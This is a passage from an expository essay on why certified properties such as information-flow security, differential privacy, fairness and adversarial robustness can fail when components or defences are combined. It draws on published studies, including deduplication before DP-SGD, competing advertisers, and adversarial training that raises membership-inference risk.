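Whatever state a restrictive system is in, it can keep confidential activity from showing in its later behavior without any change to earlier events. Connecting restrictive parts, even in a loop, therefore produces a restrictive system. The job machines don't meet the definition. An idle machine and a busy one have to be in the same group, because a confidential job turns the first into the second, but only the idle one can make the announcement when the cancel signal arrives.

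The drawback of restrictiveness is that it rejects systems that are harmless on their own. A single job machine leaks nothing by the weaker definition, and its owner may never connect it to another. To certify it as restrictive, the owner would still have to change its behaviour, most simply by removing the announcement, and so lose a useful function.

Cryptographers have a counterpart in universal composability, which Ran Canetti introduced in 2001. It compares a protocol with an ideal version of the same task. For key agreement, the ideal version might be a trusted party that picks a random key and gives it privately to both sides. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is a simulated attacker on the ideal version such that no outside observer can tell which version is running. This observer, called the environment, chooses the inputs, sees the outputs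 and can communicate with the attacker throughout.

The environment stands for whatever else might be running at the same time, including neighbouring protocols. Canetti could therefore prove in general that if a larger protocol is secure when it uses the ideal version, it remains secure when its designers substitute the real one. One team could prove that a handshake matches ideal key agreement, and another could build an encrypted channel on ideal key agreement without seeing the handshake.

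Such a proof might have exposed KRACK, but only if its model of the phone included repeated messages and the installing of keys. If the ideal version hands over each key once, a phone that hands the same key to its encryption protocol twice behaves visibly differently. A proof that used the straight-line model of 2005 would have missed the attack too, because a stronger definition doesn't help when the model leaves out a step the attack depends on.

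Universal composability is also more demanding than restrictiveness in one respect, because some tasks cannot meet it without outside help. Canetti and Marc Fischlin showed in 2001 that one such task is commitment, the digital equivalent of putting a message in a sealed envelope and opening it later. Two parties can meet the standard only with some trusted aid, such as a random string that both accept as honestly chosen. The basic theorem also requires each run of a protocol to keep its own secrets and counters. WPA2 does not do this, because separate handshakes start from the same shared secret and different mechanisms handle the same group key. Canetti and Tal Rabin extended the theorem to some kinds of shared state in 2003, but their version requires a further proof about the shared part. To use the basic theorem, designers have to keep their mechanisms' keys and counters separate from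 the start.

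## Private training after data cleaning: a privacy guarantee that no longer held

Differential privacy is the standard mathematical definition of privacy in statistics and machine learning. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Like restrictiveness and universal composability, it still holds when engineers combine parts that satisfy it, and they can add up the parts' privacy losses. But in 2023, researchers added a routine data-cleaning step before a private training process that had a correct privacy proof, and estimated a leak far larger than the proof seemed to allow.

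### What epsilon measures

An old survey technique shows the basic idea. To find out how many employees steal from work, a researcher asks each of them to flip a coin in secret. Those who get tails answer truthfully. Those who get heads flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An employee who steals says "yes" with probability 3/4, and one who doesn't steal with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore only weak evidence against the person who gave it. The researcher can still estimate the share p of employees who steal, because the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2.

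Differential privacy turns this into a general definition. Let M be a procedure that takes in a dataset and produces an output partly at random, such as a table of statistics or a trained model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

> Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. In the survey, one person's true answer changes the probability of a "yes" by a factor of 3, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

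Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that someone's record is in the data. Leaving δ aside, an output with ε = 1 can raise that to at most 73 per cent. With ε = 3 the limit is 95 per cent, and with ε = 7.5 it is above 99.9 per cent.

Like other forms of confidentiality, differential privacy is a relational property, meaning that it compares what a computation outputs on different inputs. It limits only how much one person's participation can change the output. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who stayed out of the study, but this is not a breach of differential privacy.

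### Budgets that add up

If a hospital publishes two sets of statistics about the same patients, with privacy losses of ε₁ and ε₂, their combined privacy loss is ε₁ + ε₂, according to NIST slides on the subject. When the hospital adds noise to each set independently, the probability of a particular pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. One patient's record can change the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it can change the product by a factor of at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The two δs also add up.

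Designers can therefore treat privacy as a budget. They set a total for the whole system and divide it among the parts, as *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains. A part with a larger share needs less noise and gives more accurate results, but leaves less of the budget for the others.

Under a second rule, anyone can keep computing with a private output without weakening its privacy guarantee, provided they don't go back to the raw data.

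DP-SGD, the usual way to train a neural network privately, trains in steps. In each step, it picks a random batch of records, calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of each change, sums the changes and adds noise. The cap and the noise determine the privacy loss of one step, and composition rules combine the losses from all the steps into a privacy guarantee, ε, for the whole run.

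### Anonymised tables that combine badly

Older definitions of privacy do not have such rules. The best known is k-anonymity, which requires every row of a published table to match at least k − 1 others in the details an outsider might know, such as age and postcode. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two imaginary hospitals that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her age and postcode and knows that she has visited both hospitals. Four patients in the first table match her details, and they have AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection. Six patients match in the second, and they have AIDS, flu, tuberculosis or cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists, so the employer learns that Alice has AIDS.

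Each table meets its own standard, with k = 4 and k = 6. To see how often this happens, Ganta and colleagues drew two samples from each of two census databases, with 5,000 people in common between the samples in each pair. They anonymised each sample separately with k = 5 and treated occupation as the secret. Comparing the two tables revealed the exact occupation of about 12 per cent of the shared people in one database and about 60 per cent in the other. These figures assume that an attacker can always find a person's group in a table, which is true of some anonymisation methods but not all. Two stricter versions of k-anonymity leaked less, but still considerably.

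Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in k-anonymity, because its designers never meant it for independent releases. But a hospital cannot know what every other hospital will publish. With differential privacy it doesn't need to, because the limit on how much privacy loss its own release adds holds whatever else the attacker knows. The two hospitals could design their releases separately, and Alice's total privacy loss would be at most the sum of their two limits.

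### One picture that changed 256 records

Developers commonly remove near-duplicates from their data before training, because models are much more likely to memorise an item that appears many times. Deduplication therefore helps protect privacy on its own, and earlier researchers had suggested combining it with private training for extra protection.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, showed that deduplicating data before private training can protect privacy less than private training alone, because whether deduplication keeps one record depends on the others. For example, a picture that would otherwise stay in the data may be removed because someone else's similar picture is there too.

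The researchers built a worst case from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs. They picked one training picture at random as the target and added 256 others, each similar enough to the target to count as its duplicate but too different from one another to count as duplicates. They then prepared two versions of the data, one with the target and one without, and ran standard deduplication software on both. The two versions differed in one record before cleaning and in 256 afterward.

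Next, they trained 128 models with DP-SGD, some on each version, with δ set to one in 100,000. For each model, they tried to tell whether the target had been in the original data. The definition of differential privacy limits how well anyone can do this. If an attack detects the target in a share t of the models that had it, and wrongly reports it in a share f of those that did not, then t ≤ e^ε × f + δ, and so

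> ε ≥ ln((t − δ) / f)

For example, an attack with a 90 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would show that ε is at least 4.5. Researchers use such calculations to audit privacy claims from the outside. The table below gives the results for three training runs, with the factor e^ε in brackets.

| ε certified for the training | Estimated minimum ε for cleaning and training together |
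|---|---|
| 1 (2.7) | 7.5 (1,800) |
| 1.5 (4.5) | 17 (24 million) |
| 3 (20) | 22 (3.6 billion) |

The exact values in the second column are less certain than the basic finding that the system leaked more than its certificate allowed. Even if the attack had made no mistakes on 128 models, half of them trained with the target, simple counting would establish an ε of only about 3 with 95 per cent confidence. The published figures presumably rest on a statistical extrapolation from the attack's results.

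The attacker in this experiment also had to plant pictures in the training data and know how the deduplication worked. That is plausible when a developer collects pictures from the web, but much less plausible when a hospital uses only its own records. But differential privacy must hold for every possible dataset, so one counterexample refutes a claim that the whole system has it.

### A correct proof about the cleaned data

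Debenedetti and colleagues stress that neither the analysis of DP-SGD nor their own code was at fault. The proof applies to two datasets that differ in one record when training begins, but these two differed in 256.

A rule called group privacy covers datasets that differ in several records. If two datasets differ in k records, k single-record changes turn one into the other. Each change multiplies the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε), and the guarantee weakens from ε to kε. For 256 records, a certified ε of 1 becomes 256. An estimate of 7.5 is well below that, so the experiment does not contradict the proof.

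The rule gives an even weaker guarantee when δ, the allowance for failure, is not zero, because δ then grows to k × e^((k−1)ε) × δ. With ε = 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the allowance exceeds 1 once the datasets differ in eleven records, which makes the guarantee empty because no probability exceeds 1.

The training run was private with ε = 1 for the cleaned data, but it was false to claim that the system was private with ε = 1 for the people whose data the developer had collected. A vendor could easily make the second claim when only the first is true, because both use the word "private" and the same value of ε.

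The privacy certificate of the hospital's hiring assistant could contain the same mistake. It was based on the assumption that each person appears in the data once. The target picture in the experiment also appeared only once, so a vendor who checked that assumption would have found nothing wrong. The proof holds only if adding or removing one person changes at most one record in the data that reaches the training program. Any cleaning step that compares records or calculates averages can violate this condition.

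The rule that later processing can't weaken a privacy guarantee doesn't apply to data cleaning, because cleaning comes before the private step. It also doesn't cover output filters that check a model's answers against the original training data, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that such filters can leak private information too.

### One guarantee for cleaning and training together

The group-privacy bound is valid, but it can greatly overstate the privacy loss because it treats a record that the cleaning changed slightly like one that it replaced. In *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) derived a bound that accounts for the size of the changes. They describe a cleaning step by the largest number of other records that one person's record can affect and the furthest that any of those records can move, on a scale that counts a deletion as a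 distance of 1.

Hu and colleagues' proof constructs a third dataset that lies between the two cleaned ones. It is the first dataset with all the shared records moved to their positions in the second. These are many small changes, and Hu and colleagues introduced a variant of differential privacy that limits their combined effect. The third dataset differs from the second by only one record, which ordinary differential privacy covers. Combining the two limits gives a guarantee for the whole pipeline.

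The results are easiest to compare for the simplest private methods, which add noise to a statistic or choose at random among several options. In the table, n is the size of the dataset and p is the number of records one person can affect. The last two columns apply the formulas to invented examples.

| Cleaning step | Joint bound | Example | Group privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in p missing values with the average | ε × (1 + 2p/(n − p)) | 1.11ε, if 500 of 10,000 are missing | 501ε |
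| Replace near-duplicates within distance η by their average | ε × (1 + ηp) | 3ε, if p = 20 and η = 0.1 | 21ε |
| Delete near-duplicates | ε × (1 + p) | 21ε, if p = 20 | 21ε |

Filling in a modest number of missing values weakens the privacy guarantee very little, because one person's data barely shifts the average. But a deleted record counts as having moved the full distance, so in this simple case the joint bound is no better than group privacy and is useful only when p is small.

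Hu and colleagues argue that p is usually small, since realistic datasets contain few near-duplicates of any one item. But p has to be small for every dataset the guarantee covers, not just the one being used. They note that their bound reduces to group privacy on a dataset like the one Debenedetti and colleagues built, where a single record can affect all the others. In that case, their method would have corrected the certificate without making the system private.

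The loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) also has to be smooth, with a known limit on how steep it gets. That is reasonable for simple models but hard to establish for deep neural networks. The paper's main summary of bounds has no entry for deduplication followed by DP-SGD with random batches, the usual form of DP-SGD.

Hu and colleagues also offer a way to cover every dataset. Before training, the program estimates how many records would have to change to turn the dataset into a problematic one. It adds noise to this estimate and, if the result is too low, returns nothing. The test uses up some of the privacy budget, and a developer with unusual data may end up without a model. Hu and colleagues worked this out in full for private training that follows principal component analysis, a common method of simplifying data, and write that the same approach works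 for other combinations.

### Making the cleaning private

Another option is to make the cleaning step differentially private as well and add up the privacy budgets for cleaning and training. Hu and colleagues were wary of this because private cleaning can greatly reduce accuracy and each new private algorithm could introduce errors. More recent work suggests that the loss of accuracy is sometimes modest.

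Programs that generate synthetic data, artificial records that stand in for real ones, often begin by sorting each column of numbers into bins, and many read the smallest and largest values straight from the private data. Ganev, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Data Domain Extraction on Synthetic Data Privacy*, tested this with a table of wines. They chose a wine with values of 289 and 440 in two columns where the highest values among the other wines were 146.5 and 366.5. An attacker then tried to tell from the synthetic data whether that wine had been in the original table.

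When the program took its ranges from the data, the attacker was almost always right, even though the model that generated the records was differentially private. When the ranges came from outside or from a private estimate, the attacker did no better than chance in all but one case. The version with private estimates used an ε of 1 to prepare the data and another 1 for the model, for a combined guarantee of ε = 2. A larger study by the same team, *The Importance of Being Discrete* (2025), found that estimating the ranges privately made the synthetic data about 4 per cent less useful on average.

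The failed attacks are weaker evidence of privacy than the budget of 2. The same attack also failed when the researchers set ε to 100 for both steps, which provides practically no privacy guarantee. The attack seems to have worked mainly by detecting the ranges, so a different one might still succeed.

Ganev and colleagues recommend taking the ranges from a trusted public source, such as a census codebook, which uses none of the privacy budget. Where no such source exists, developers could ask a language model for plausible limits instead of looking at the data. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) tests this approach on five datasets. Developers also have to account for the trial runs they use to compare settings, and *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee* (2025) offers a private method for making those comparisons.

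Private data can leak even if the model never trains on it. Some developers use a small private dataset only to decide which public items to train on. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) showed that the finished model can still reveal which private records guided the choice. In a test with 100 satellite images, the attack identified 21.4 per cent of the images that had guided the selection, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The attacker had to add a few altered items to the public pool. To save computing time, the researchers confirmed only once that a trained model carries detectable traces of such items, and after that they recorded which ones were selected.

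Making the selection differentially private largely stopped the leak. In a separate test of the more vulnerable of two selection methods, setting ε to 10 cut the share of identified records from 98.4 per cent to 1.1 per cent, about the same as guessing. The formal guarantee at ε = 10 is still weak, because it allows one record to change a probability by a factor of up to 22,000.

### Whether the proof matches the program

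All these calculations hold only if the proof of DP-SGD describes the program that actually runs. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found a mismatch between the two here as well. In each training step, many programs divide the noisy sum of changes by the size of the batch, or by its expected size. Dividing by a fixed number would not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it only processes an output that is already private. But these divisors depend on how many records are in the dataset, so dividing by them uses the raw data again. One person's effect on any single number in the model is tiny, but it adds up across the many numbers in the model.

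Wang and colleagues audited four published methods, three of which rely on Opacus, Meta's widely used library for private training. All four leaked more than the usual proof allows. The audits covered only single training steps on small datasets, so they do not show how much a full training run would leak.

A buyer cannot detect any of these problems from the value of ε. In March 2025 NIST finalized its advice on judging vendors' claims, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). It includes a pyramid with ε at the top, threats such as poor security in the middle and data collection at the bottom. The protection at each level depends on the levels below it, so an evaluator has to examine them all.

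Better documentation would make that easier. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, built a prototype public register and filled it with 21 real uses of differential privacy. Their standard form covers what cleaning took place before the private step and whether the organisation counted the resulting privacy loss, but only at the most detailed of three levels of disclosure. An organisation could register at the middle level and report an ε of 1 without mentioning that it had removed near-duplicates first.

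## Competing advertisers: fair decisions that combine into unfair outcomes

Fairness has no general rule like the one for adding up privacy losses. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that two advertisers can each treat people fairly, yet their competition for the same space on a web page can hide a job advert from qualified people.

Their main definition is individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar chances. Someone first has to choose a measure of similarity for the task. It gives any two people u and v a distance D(u, v), from 0 for people who are equally suited to 1 for people who are as different as possible. If p is a person's probability of a "yes", the decision is individually fair when, for every pair,

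> |p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v)

Two applicants at a distance of 0.1 may have interview chances of 60 and 50 per cent, but not 60 and 40. Equally qualified applicants must have the same chance. The main practical obstacle is that somebody has to supply the distances, and for most tasks there is no agreed way to do it.

Group fairness avoids this by comparing averages between groups, such as the shortlisting rates in the hospital's fairness certificate. Some versions count only qualified people. An auditor can measure these averages without comparing individuals, but an average can hide bad treatment of some people within a group.

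### One slot, two fair advertisers

Suppose an employer and a grocery delivery service compete for the only advert slot on a web page. Ana and Beth are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. The grocer thinks Ana is much more likely to become a customer, so it bids for her with probability 0.9 and for Beth with probability 0.3. This is also fair, as long as the two women are at least 0.6 apart on the grocer's own measure.

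The grocer pays more, so its advert appears whenever both bid. Ana sees the job advert only if the grocer stays out and the employer bids, and the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. For Beth the probability is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Beth is seven times as likely as Ana to see the job advert, although the employer treated them identically.

The proof idea is the same calculation with letters. If the grocer bids with probabilities p_u and p_v, and the employer bids for both people with probability p′, the difference in their chances of seeing the job advert is

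> (1 − p_u)p′ − (1 − p_v)p′ = p′(p_v − p_u)

This is zero only if the employer never bids or the grocer treats the two people alike. The employer cannot correct it by treating them alike, because the grocer's preferences already determine who is available.

Dwork and Ilvento's more general theorem covers any two tasks whose measures place some people at a distance strictly between 0 and 1, and any rule for choosing a winner when both advertisers bid. In every such case, some bidders would be fair on their own but unfair in competition. Where no two people are equally qualified, the proof starts with an employer whose bids for two people already differ as much as the measure allows, then adds a grocer who prefers the less qualified person. Such a grocer can always push the two people's chances of seeing the job ad further apart, because individual fairness limits the difference between two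 probabilities but not their ratio. For example, bid probabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 differ by only 0.08, but the second is five times the first.

The theorem proves only that unfair combinations exist, so Dwork and Ilvento ran a simulation to get some idea of how common they are. They simulated 100 students who could be invited to a seminar or to a free pizza lunch held at the same time, but not both. Each invitation system was individually fair. When the seminar took priority, 23 per cent of pairs of students had chances of a pizza invitation that differed by more than the measure allowed. Settling ties with a fair coin made the violations smaller but spread them to both events, affecting 20.5 per cent of pairs for pizza and 14 per cent for the seminar. The students were invented and their preferences drawn at random, so the percentages are weak evidence about real advertising, but the problem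 arose without specially chosen bids.

### Tossing the coin first

Dwork and Ilvento's repair, RandomizeThenClassify, also uses a coin, but the platform tosses it before anyone bids. The coin picks one advertiser, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advert. Ana and Beth then each see the job advert with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The table compares the three rules, with Ana's probability first in each cell and Beth's second.

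| Rule | Job advert | Grocery advert | Empty slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer wins ties | 0.08, 0.56 | 0.90, 0.30 | 0.02, 0.14 |
| Coin settles ties | 0.44, 0.68 | 0.54, 0.18 | 0.02, 0.14 |
| Coin picks the advertiser first | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.45 |

The last rule works because it multiplies every person's chance by the same number. The platform can weight the coin towards one advertiser, as long as it uses the same weighting for everyone. It can apply the rule by itself, without the advertisers having to share their plans or change their bidding.

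This repair leaves some of the platform's advert slots empty. For Ana and Beth together, the expected number of adverts shown falls by about a quarter, from 1.84 to 1.40. The employer gains and the whole loss falls on the grocer, who was paying more, so revenue would fall by more than a quarter. In the student simulation, the repair reduced each event's value, measured by how well the invitations matched the students, by about half. Raising every invitation probability by 10 per cent cut the loss to about 40 per cent.

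Offering an unused slot to the other advertiser brings back the unfairness, because it produces exactly the probabilities in the middle row.

### An unfair-looking part in a fair system

The employer could also correct the problem alone, by bidding unfairly. The grocer leaves Ana's slot free with probability 0.1 and Beth's with probability 0.7. If the employer still bids for Ana with probability 0.8 but bids for Beth a seventh as often as for Ana, each sees the job advert with probability 0.08. Dwork and Ilvento prove that this kind of adjustment works whenever each person's slot has some chance of being left free.

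An auditor who examined only the employer's bids would find probabilities of 0.8 and 0.11 for two equally qualified women and would report discrimination. That would be true of the bids but not of the system as a whole. So neither passing nor failing a component test settles whether the system is fair.

Few employers should want this repair, because it achieves equality by taking the advert away from Beth, and Ana gains nothing. It also depends on the grocer's exact behaviour. If the grocer stops advertising, the employer's adjusted bids immediately become real discrimination. Dwork and Ilvento suggest that developers could publish, with each decision system, the inputs they expect, the order in which people arrive and what happens to the decisions afterwards. That would make a fairness certificate more like a contract, although they warn that such details could expose private information.

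Coordination can also make outcomes fairer without levelling down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that perfect fairness is often impossible when decisions are all-or-nothing, so most guarantees tolerate a little unfairness. If independent systems all put the same people at a slight disadvantage, the disadvantages add up, but systems that decide together can sometimes make them cancel out.

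### What equal averages can hide

Competition can also undermine group fairness, and the obvious correction may improve the audit result without helping the people affected. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women visit a site, 50 of the women are new mothers, and a shop outbids everyone else for the new mothers. An employer who bids for each visitor with probability 0.5 reaches 50 men but 25 women. If the employer then bids for every woman, the advert reaches 50 men and 50 women, but still no new mothers.

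Dwork and Ilvento describe this pattern without the numbers. They note that an employer may have no data on who is a parent, and may not be allowed to collect any, so testing more subgroups might not reveal the problem.

The basic effect also occurs in practice. Dwork and Ilvento cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of adverts for careers in science and technology. The adverts were meant to be gender-neutral, but delivery was uneven because other advertisers were competing heavily for the attention of certain groups. A separate study by Amit Datta and colleagues also found that men and women saw different adverts, but took no position on the cause, which could have been competition, or discrimination by an advertiser or the platform. Uneven delivery alone therefore does not show which part of the system, if any, is at fault.

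### Applying to several colleges

Fair decisions can also combine into an unfair outcome when they concern the same thing. A student may care most about getting into at least one college. Suppose each college admits one applicant with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01, and the fairness measure allows a difference of at most 0.49 between them. If both apply to two such colleges that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 0.75 and about 0.02. The difference grows to 0.73, although each college is fair by the measure.

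This unfairness is milder than the unfairness in advertising. The gap in the chance of at least one offer can never exceed the sum of the gaps at the separate colleges, and with enough applications it shrinks again as everybody's chance approaches 1. If one applicant has a 0.5 chance at each college and another has a 0.1 chance, the gap is larger than at a single college for two to eight applications and smaller beyond that. Students make about two to eight applications. Dwork and Ilvento also found that if the colleges are fair and every applicant has at least an even chance at each one, the chance of at least one offer is fair too. A student who can afford more application fees still has an advantage that no college's own audit would detect.

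A different definition helps here. Mossé (2023), in *Multiplicative Metric Fairness Under Composition*, studied a version that limits the ratio of two people's chances instead of the difference:

> p_u ≤ p_v × e^D(u, v)

The ratio version has the same form as differential privacy without δ, and it combines almost as neatly. If a person needs a "yes" from every decision-maker, such as both the admissions office and the financial aid office, the combined decision is fair for the sum of the distances. If one "yes" is enough, it is fair for the largest distance. The ratio version also rules out something the usual definition allows, where many highly selective universities each give one applicant a tiny chance and a similar applicant none. With enough applications, the first applicant is almost certain to get in somewhere, while the second never will.

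Ana's case is still unfair under the ratio definition. She and Beth are equally qualified, so their distance for the job is 0 and their chances of seeing the ad must be identical, but those chances differ by a factor of seven. Mossé's rule for required approvals would add the grocer's distance to the employer's, but how likely someone is to buy groceries should not affect whether they see a job ad.

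### Queues and promotions

Employers often consider candidates one at a time and stop when the posts are full. Even if they assess each candidate fairly, those who apply late may never be considered, and people with friends at the company tend to hear about a vacancy first. Software can also put people in an arbitrary order. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a bank whose loan tool hides applicants' names but sorts them alphabetically, so that Adams gets a decision while there is still money to lend and Zou does not.

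If the employer has the full list, shuffling it before applying a fair assessment solves the problem. If candidates arrive in an order that someone else controls and nobody knows how many will come, no fair method can fill a fixed number, n, of posts. The employer has to accept the first n candidates in case there are no more, which leaves the next one with no chance.

Later decisions about a person can depend on who else was selected earlier. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Suppose two equally good candidates have the same chance of being hired, but the company always puts one in a team with a far stronger colleague and the other with a far weaker one. If hired, the first is never promoted and the second always is, although the hiring and each manager's comparison of team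 members were fair. The company may even have meant well, for example by giving every minority recruit a senior mentor on the team.

The damage was limited in the college example, but here two fair stages can produce any amount of unfairness, and checking each stage separately will not reveal it. Testing the whole pipeline would catch the problem in this example, but Dwork and colleagues object that it gives little guidance on how to design each stage and ties the company to one fixed procedure, when companies change their pay and promotion rules all the time.

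They propose instead that the company describe in advance the range of scoring rules managers may use, then design the hiring stage so that similar candidates have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. The whole pipeline is then fair for every scoring rule in that range, and managers can switch between rules without a new proof. This closely resembles the assume-guarantee reasoning in the taxiing case, because the hiring stage guarantees a fair outcome assuming managers stay within the range.

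### When fair scores do combine

The results for modular certification are more encouraging in recommender systems, which often multiply scores from models that separate teams have built. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) begins with an example in which this goes wrong. A bookshop multiplies the predicted chance that a customer clicks on a book by the rating the customer would then give it.

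| | Non-white author, book 1 | Non-white author, book 2 | White author, book 1 | White author, book 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking the books by either score alone puts one from each group in the top two. Ranking them by the product of the scores puts both white authors' books in the top two, because multiplying favours books with two middling scores over books with one high score and one low.

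Wang and colleagues then give a condition under which this cannot happen. Multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms. If the logarithms are distributed symmetrically in each group, their median equals their mean, and the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So if each model gives both groups the same median score, and the sums of the logarithms are also symmetric, the combined score has the same median in both groups. Whether the sums are symmetric depends on how the scores relate to each other, so no team can check this by looking only at its own model.

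In simulations on two artificial datasets, one group began with about 76 per cent of the exposure, a measure that gives more weight to higher positions in the ranking. Correcting both scores reduced this to 48 per cent, close to an equal share, in the dataset where the scores were independent. In the second dataset, members of the other group with high first scores tended to have low second scores, and the same correction left the favoured group with 63 per cent. When a cruder correction was used on the second dataset, fixing only the second score left the favoured group with 58 per cent, but fixing both left it with 70 per cent.

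Separate corrections worked better on real data. When equally large groups were compared, ranking people in a German credit dataset by a product of four factors gave men 61 per cent of the exposure. Correcting all four factors separately cut that to 54 per cent. Most of the scores were roughly symmetric, as the theorem requires. Wang and colleagues also examined a large commercial recommender system. It ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one 74 per cent of the time when the clicked item came from one group, but only 59 per cent when it came from the other. In a simulation, correcting the click model alone reduced the gap from 15.5 to 8.9 percentage points. No single correction was enough to close the gap, but correcting all the models separately largely did.

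This is good evidence that component-by-component work can succeed, but it doesn't show that component certificates are sufficient, because the researchers knew the work had succeeded only after they measured the final ranking. Their method is useful because it lets a company simulate a correction to each model and check the effect on the whole system before retraining anything.

### Language models that decide together

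Recent measurements on language models are less clear-cut. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, built 20 systems in which three models discuss a case until they agree. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 in one task and whether a person was a credit risk in another. The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three systems on the income task. The last column gives the results for two ways of organising the discussion.

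| Models | Each model alone | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3, 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2, 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0, 9.9 |

The first system was less fair than any of its models, and the second was fairer than all of its own. Across all the systems, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3 per cent on the income data and 8 per cent on the credit data. But in the worst 5 per cent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 per cent on the income data and 45 per cent on the credit data, and in the worst 1 per cent it more than doubled.

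Madigan and colleagues' conclusion that a system's bias cannot be predicted from its models' bias may be a little strong. The income test used only 488 people, so a change of two percentage points in one group's accuracy means that fewer than ten people received a different answer, and some of the differences in the table could be chance. The most extreme increases are also proportional, which makes them look enormous when a model's own gap was close to zero. Their advice to test the combined system before using it for lending does not depend on bias being entirely unpredictable. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes it as largely unknown whether interaction between agents raises or lowers bias in the final predictions.

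Sometimes correcting one well-chosen component is enough to reduce bias in a system's output. Many language-model products search a collection of documents, use a second model, called a reranker, to order the results, and write an answer from the top few. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports reducing bias in the final answers by changing the reranker alone. The search stage was a worse place to intervene because later stages cannot recover documents that the search leaves out. The engineers had to measure the final answers, but did not need a fairness certificate for every part of the pipeline.

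## One model, several defences: when improving one property weakens another

In the cases so far, certificates failed to add up because engineers connected separate processes, such as a cleaning step and a training run. This can also happen with a single model on its own. Developers usually earn a certificate for robustness, privacy or fairness by changing how they train the model. Each change produces a different model, and the earlier model's certificates may not hold for it.

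### Robust classifiers that reveal their training data

A classifier can recognise nearly every photograph in a test and still fail on the same photographs after someone alters each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples. The usual defence is adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the small alteration of each training photograph that most misleads the current model, then trains the model on the altered photograph with its correct label.

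Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested how defending a model against adversarial examples affects privacy. They used membership inference, an attack in which someone who already has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a correct guess can reveal that a person was a patient there. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. Half of the records tested came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

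The table compares two models trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of photographs used in the deduplication experiment. The alterations could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pictures | 100% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy on new pictures | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy on altered training pictures | 0% | 96.1% |
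| Accuracy on altered new pictures | 0% | 46.6% |
| Accuracy of the best membership attack | 57.4% | 75.7% |

With adversarial training, the model withstands the alterations on almost half of new pictures instead of none. But the membership attack also improved, from 7 points better than guessing to 26. Song and colleagues gave the attacker the best possible threshold, so a real attacker using this method would do somewhat worse.

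The third and fourth rows explain most of the leak. The robust model withstands alterations to 96 per cent of the pictures it trained on, but only 47 per cent of the others. An attacker could ignore confidence, alter a picture and guess "in the training data" if the model still classifies it correctly, or "not in the training data" if it doesn't. This method would be right for 96.1 per cent of training pictures and 53.4 per cent of new ones, or 74.7 per cent on average, which is nearly as good as the best attack. Training can enforce robustness only around the pictures it uses, although engineers want the model to be robust everywhere.

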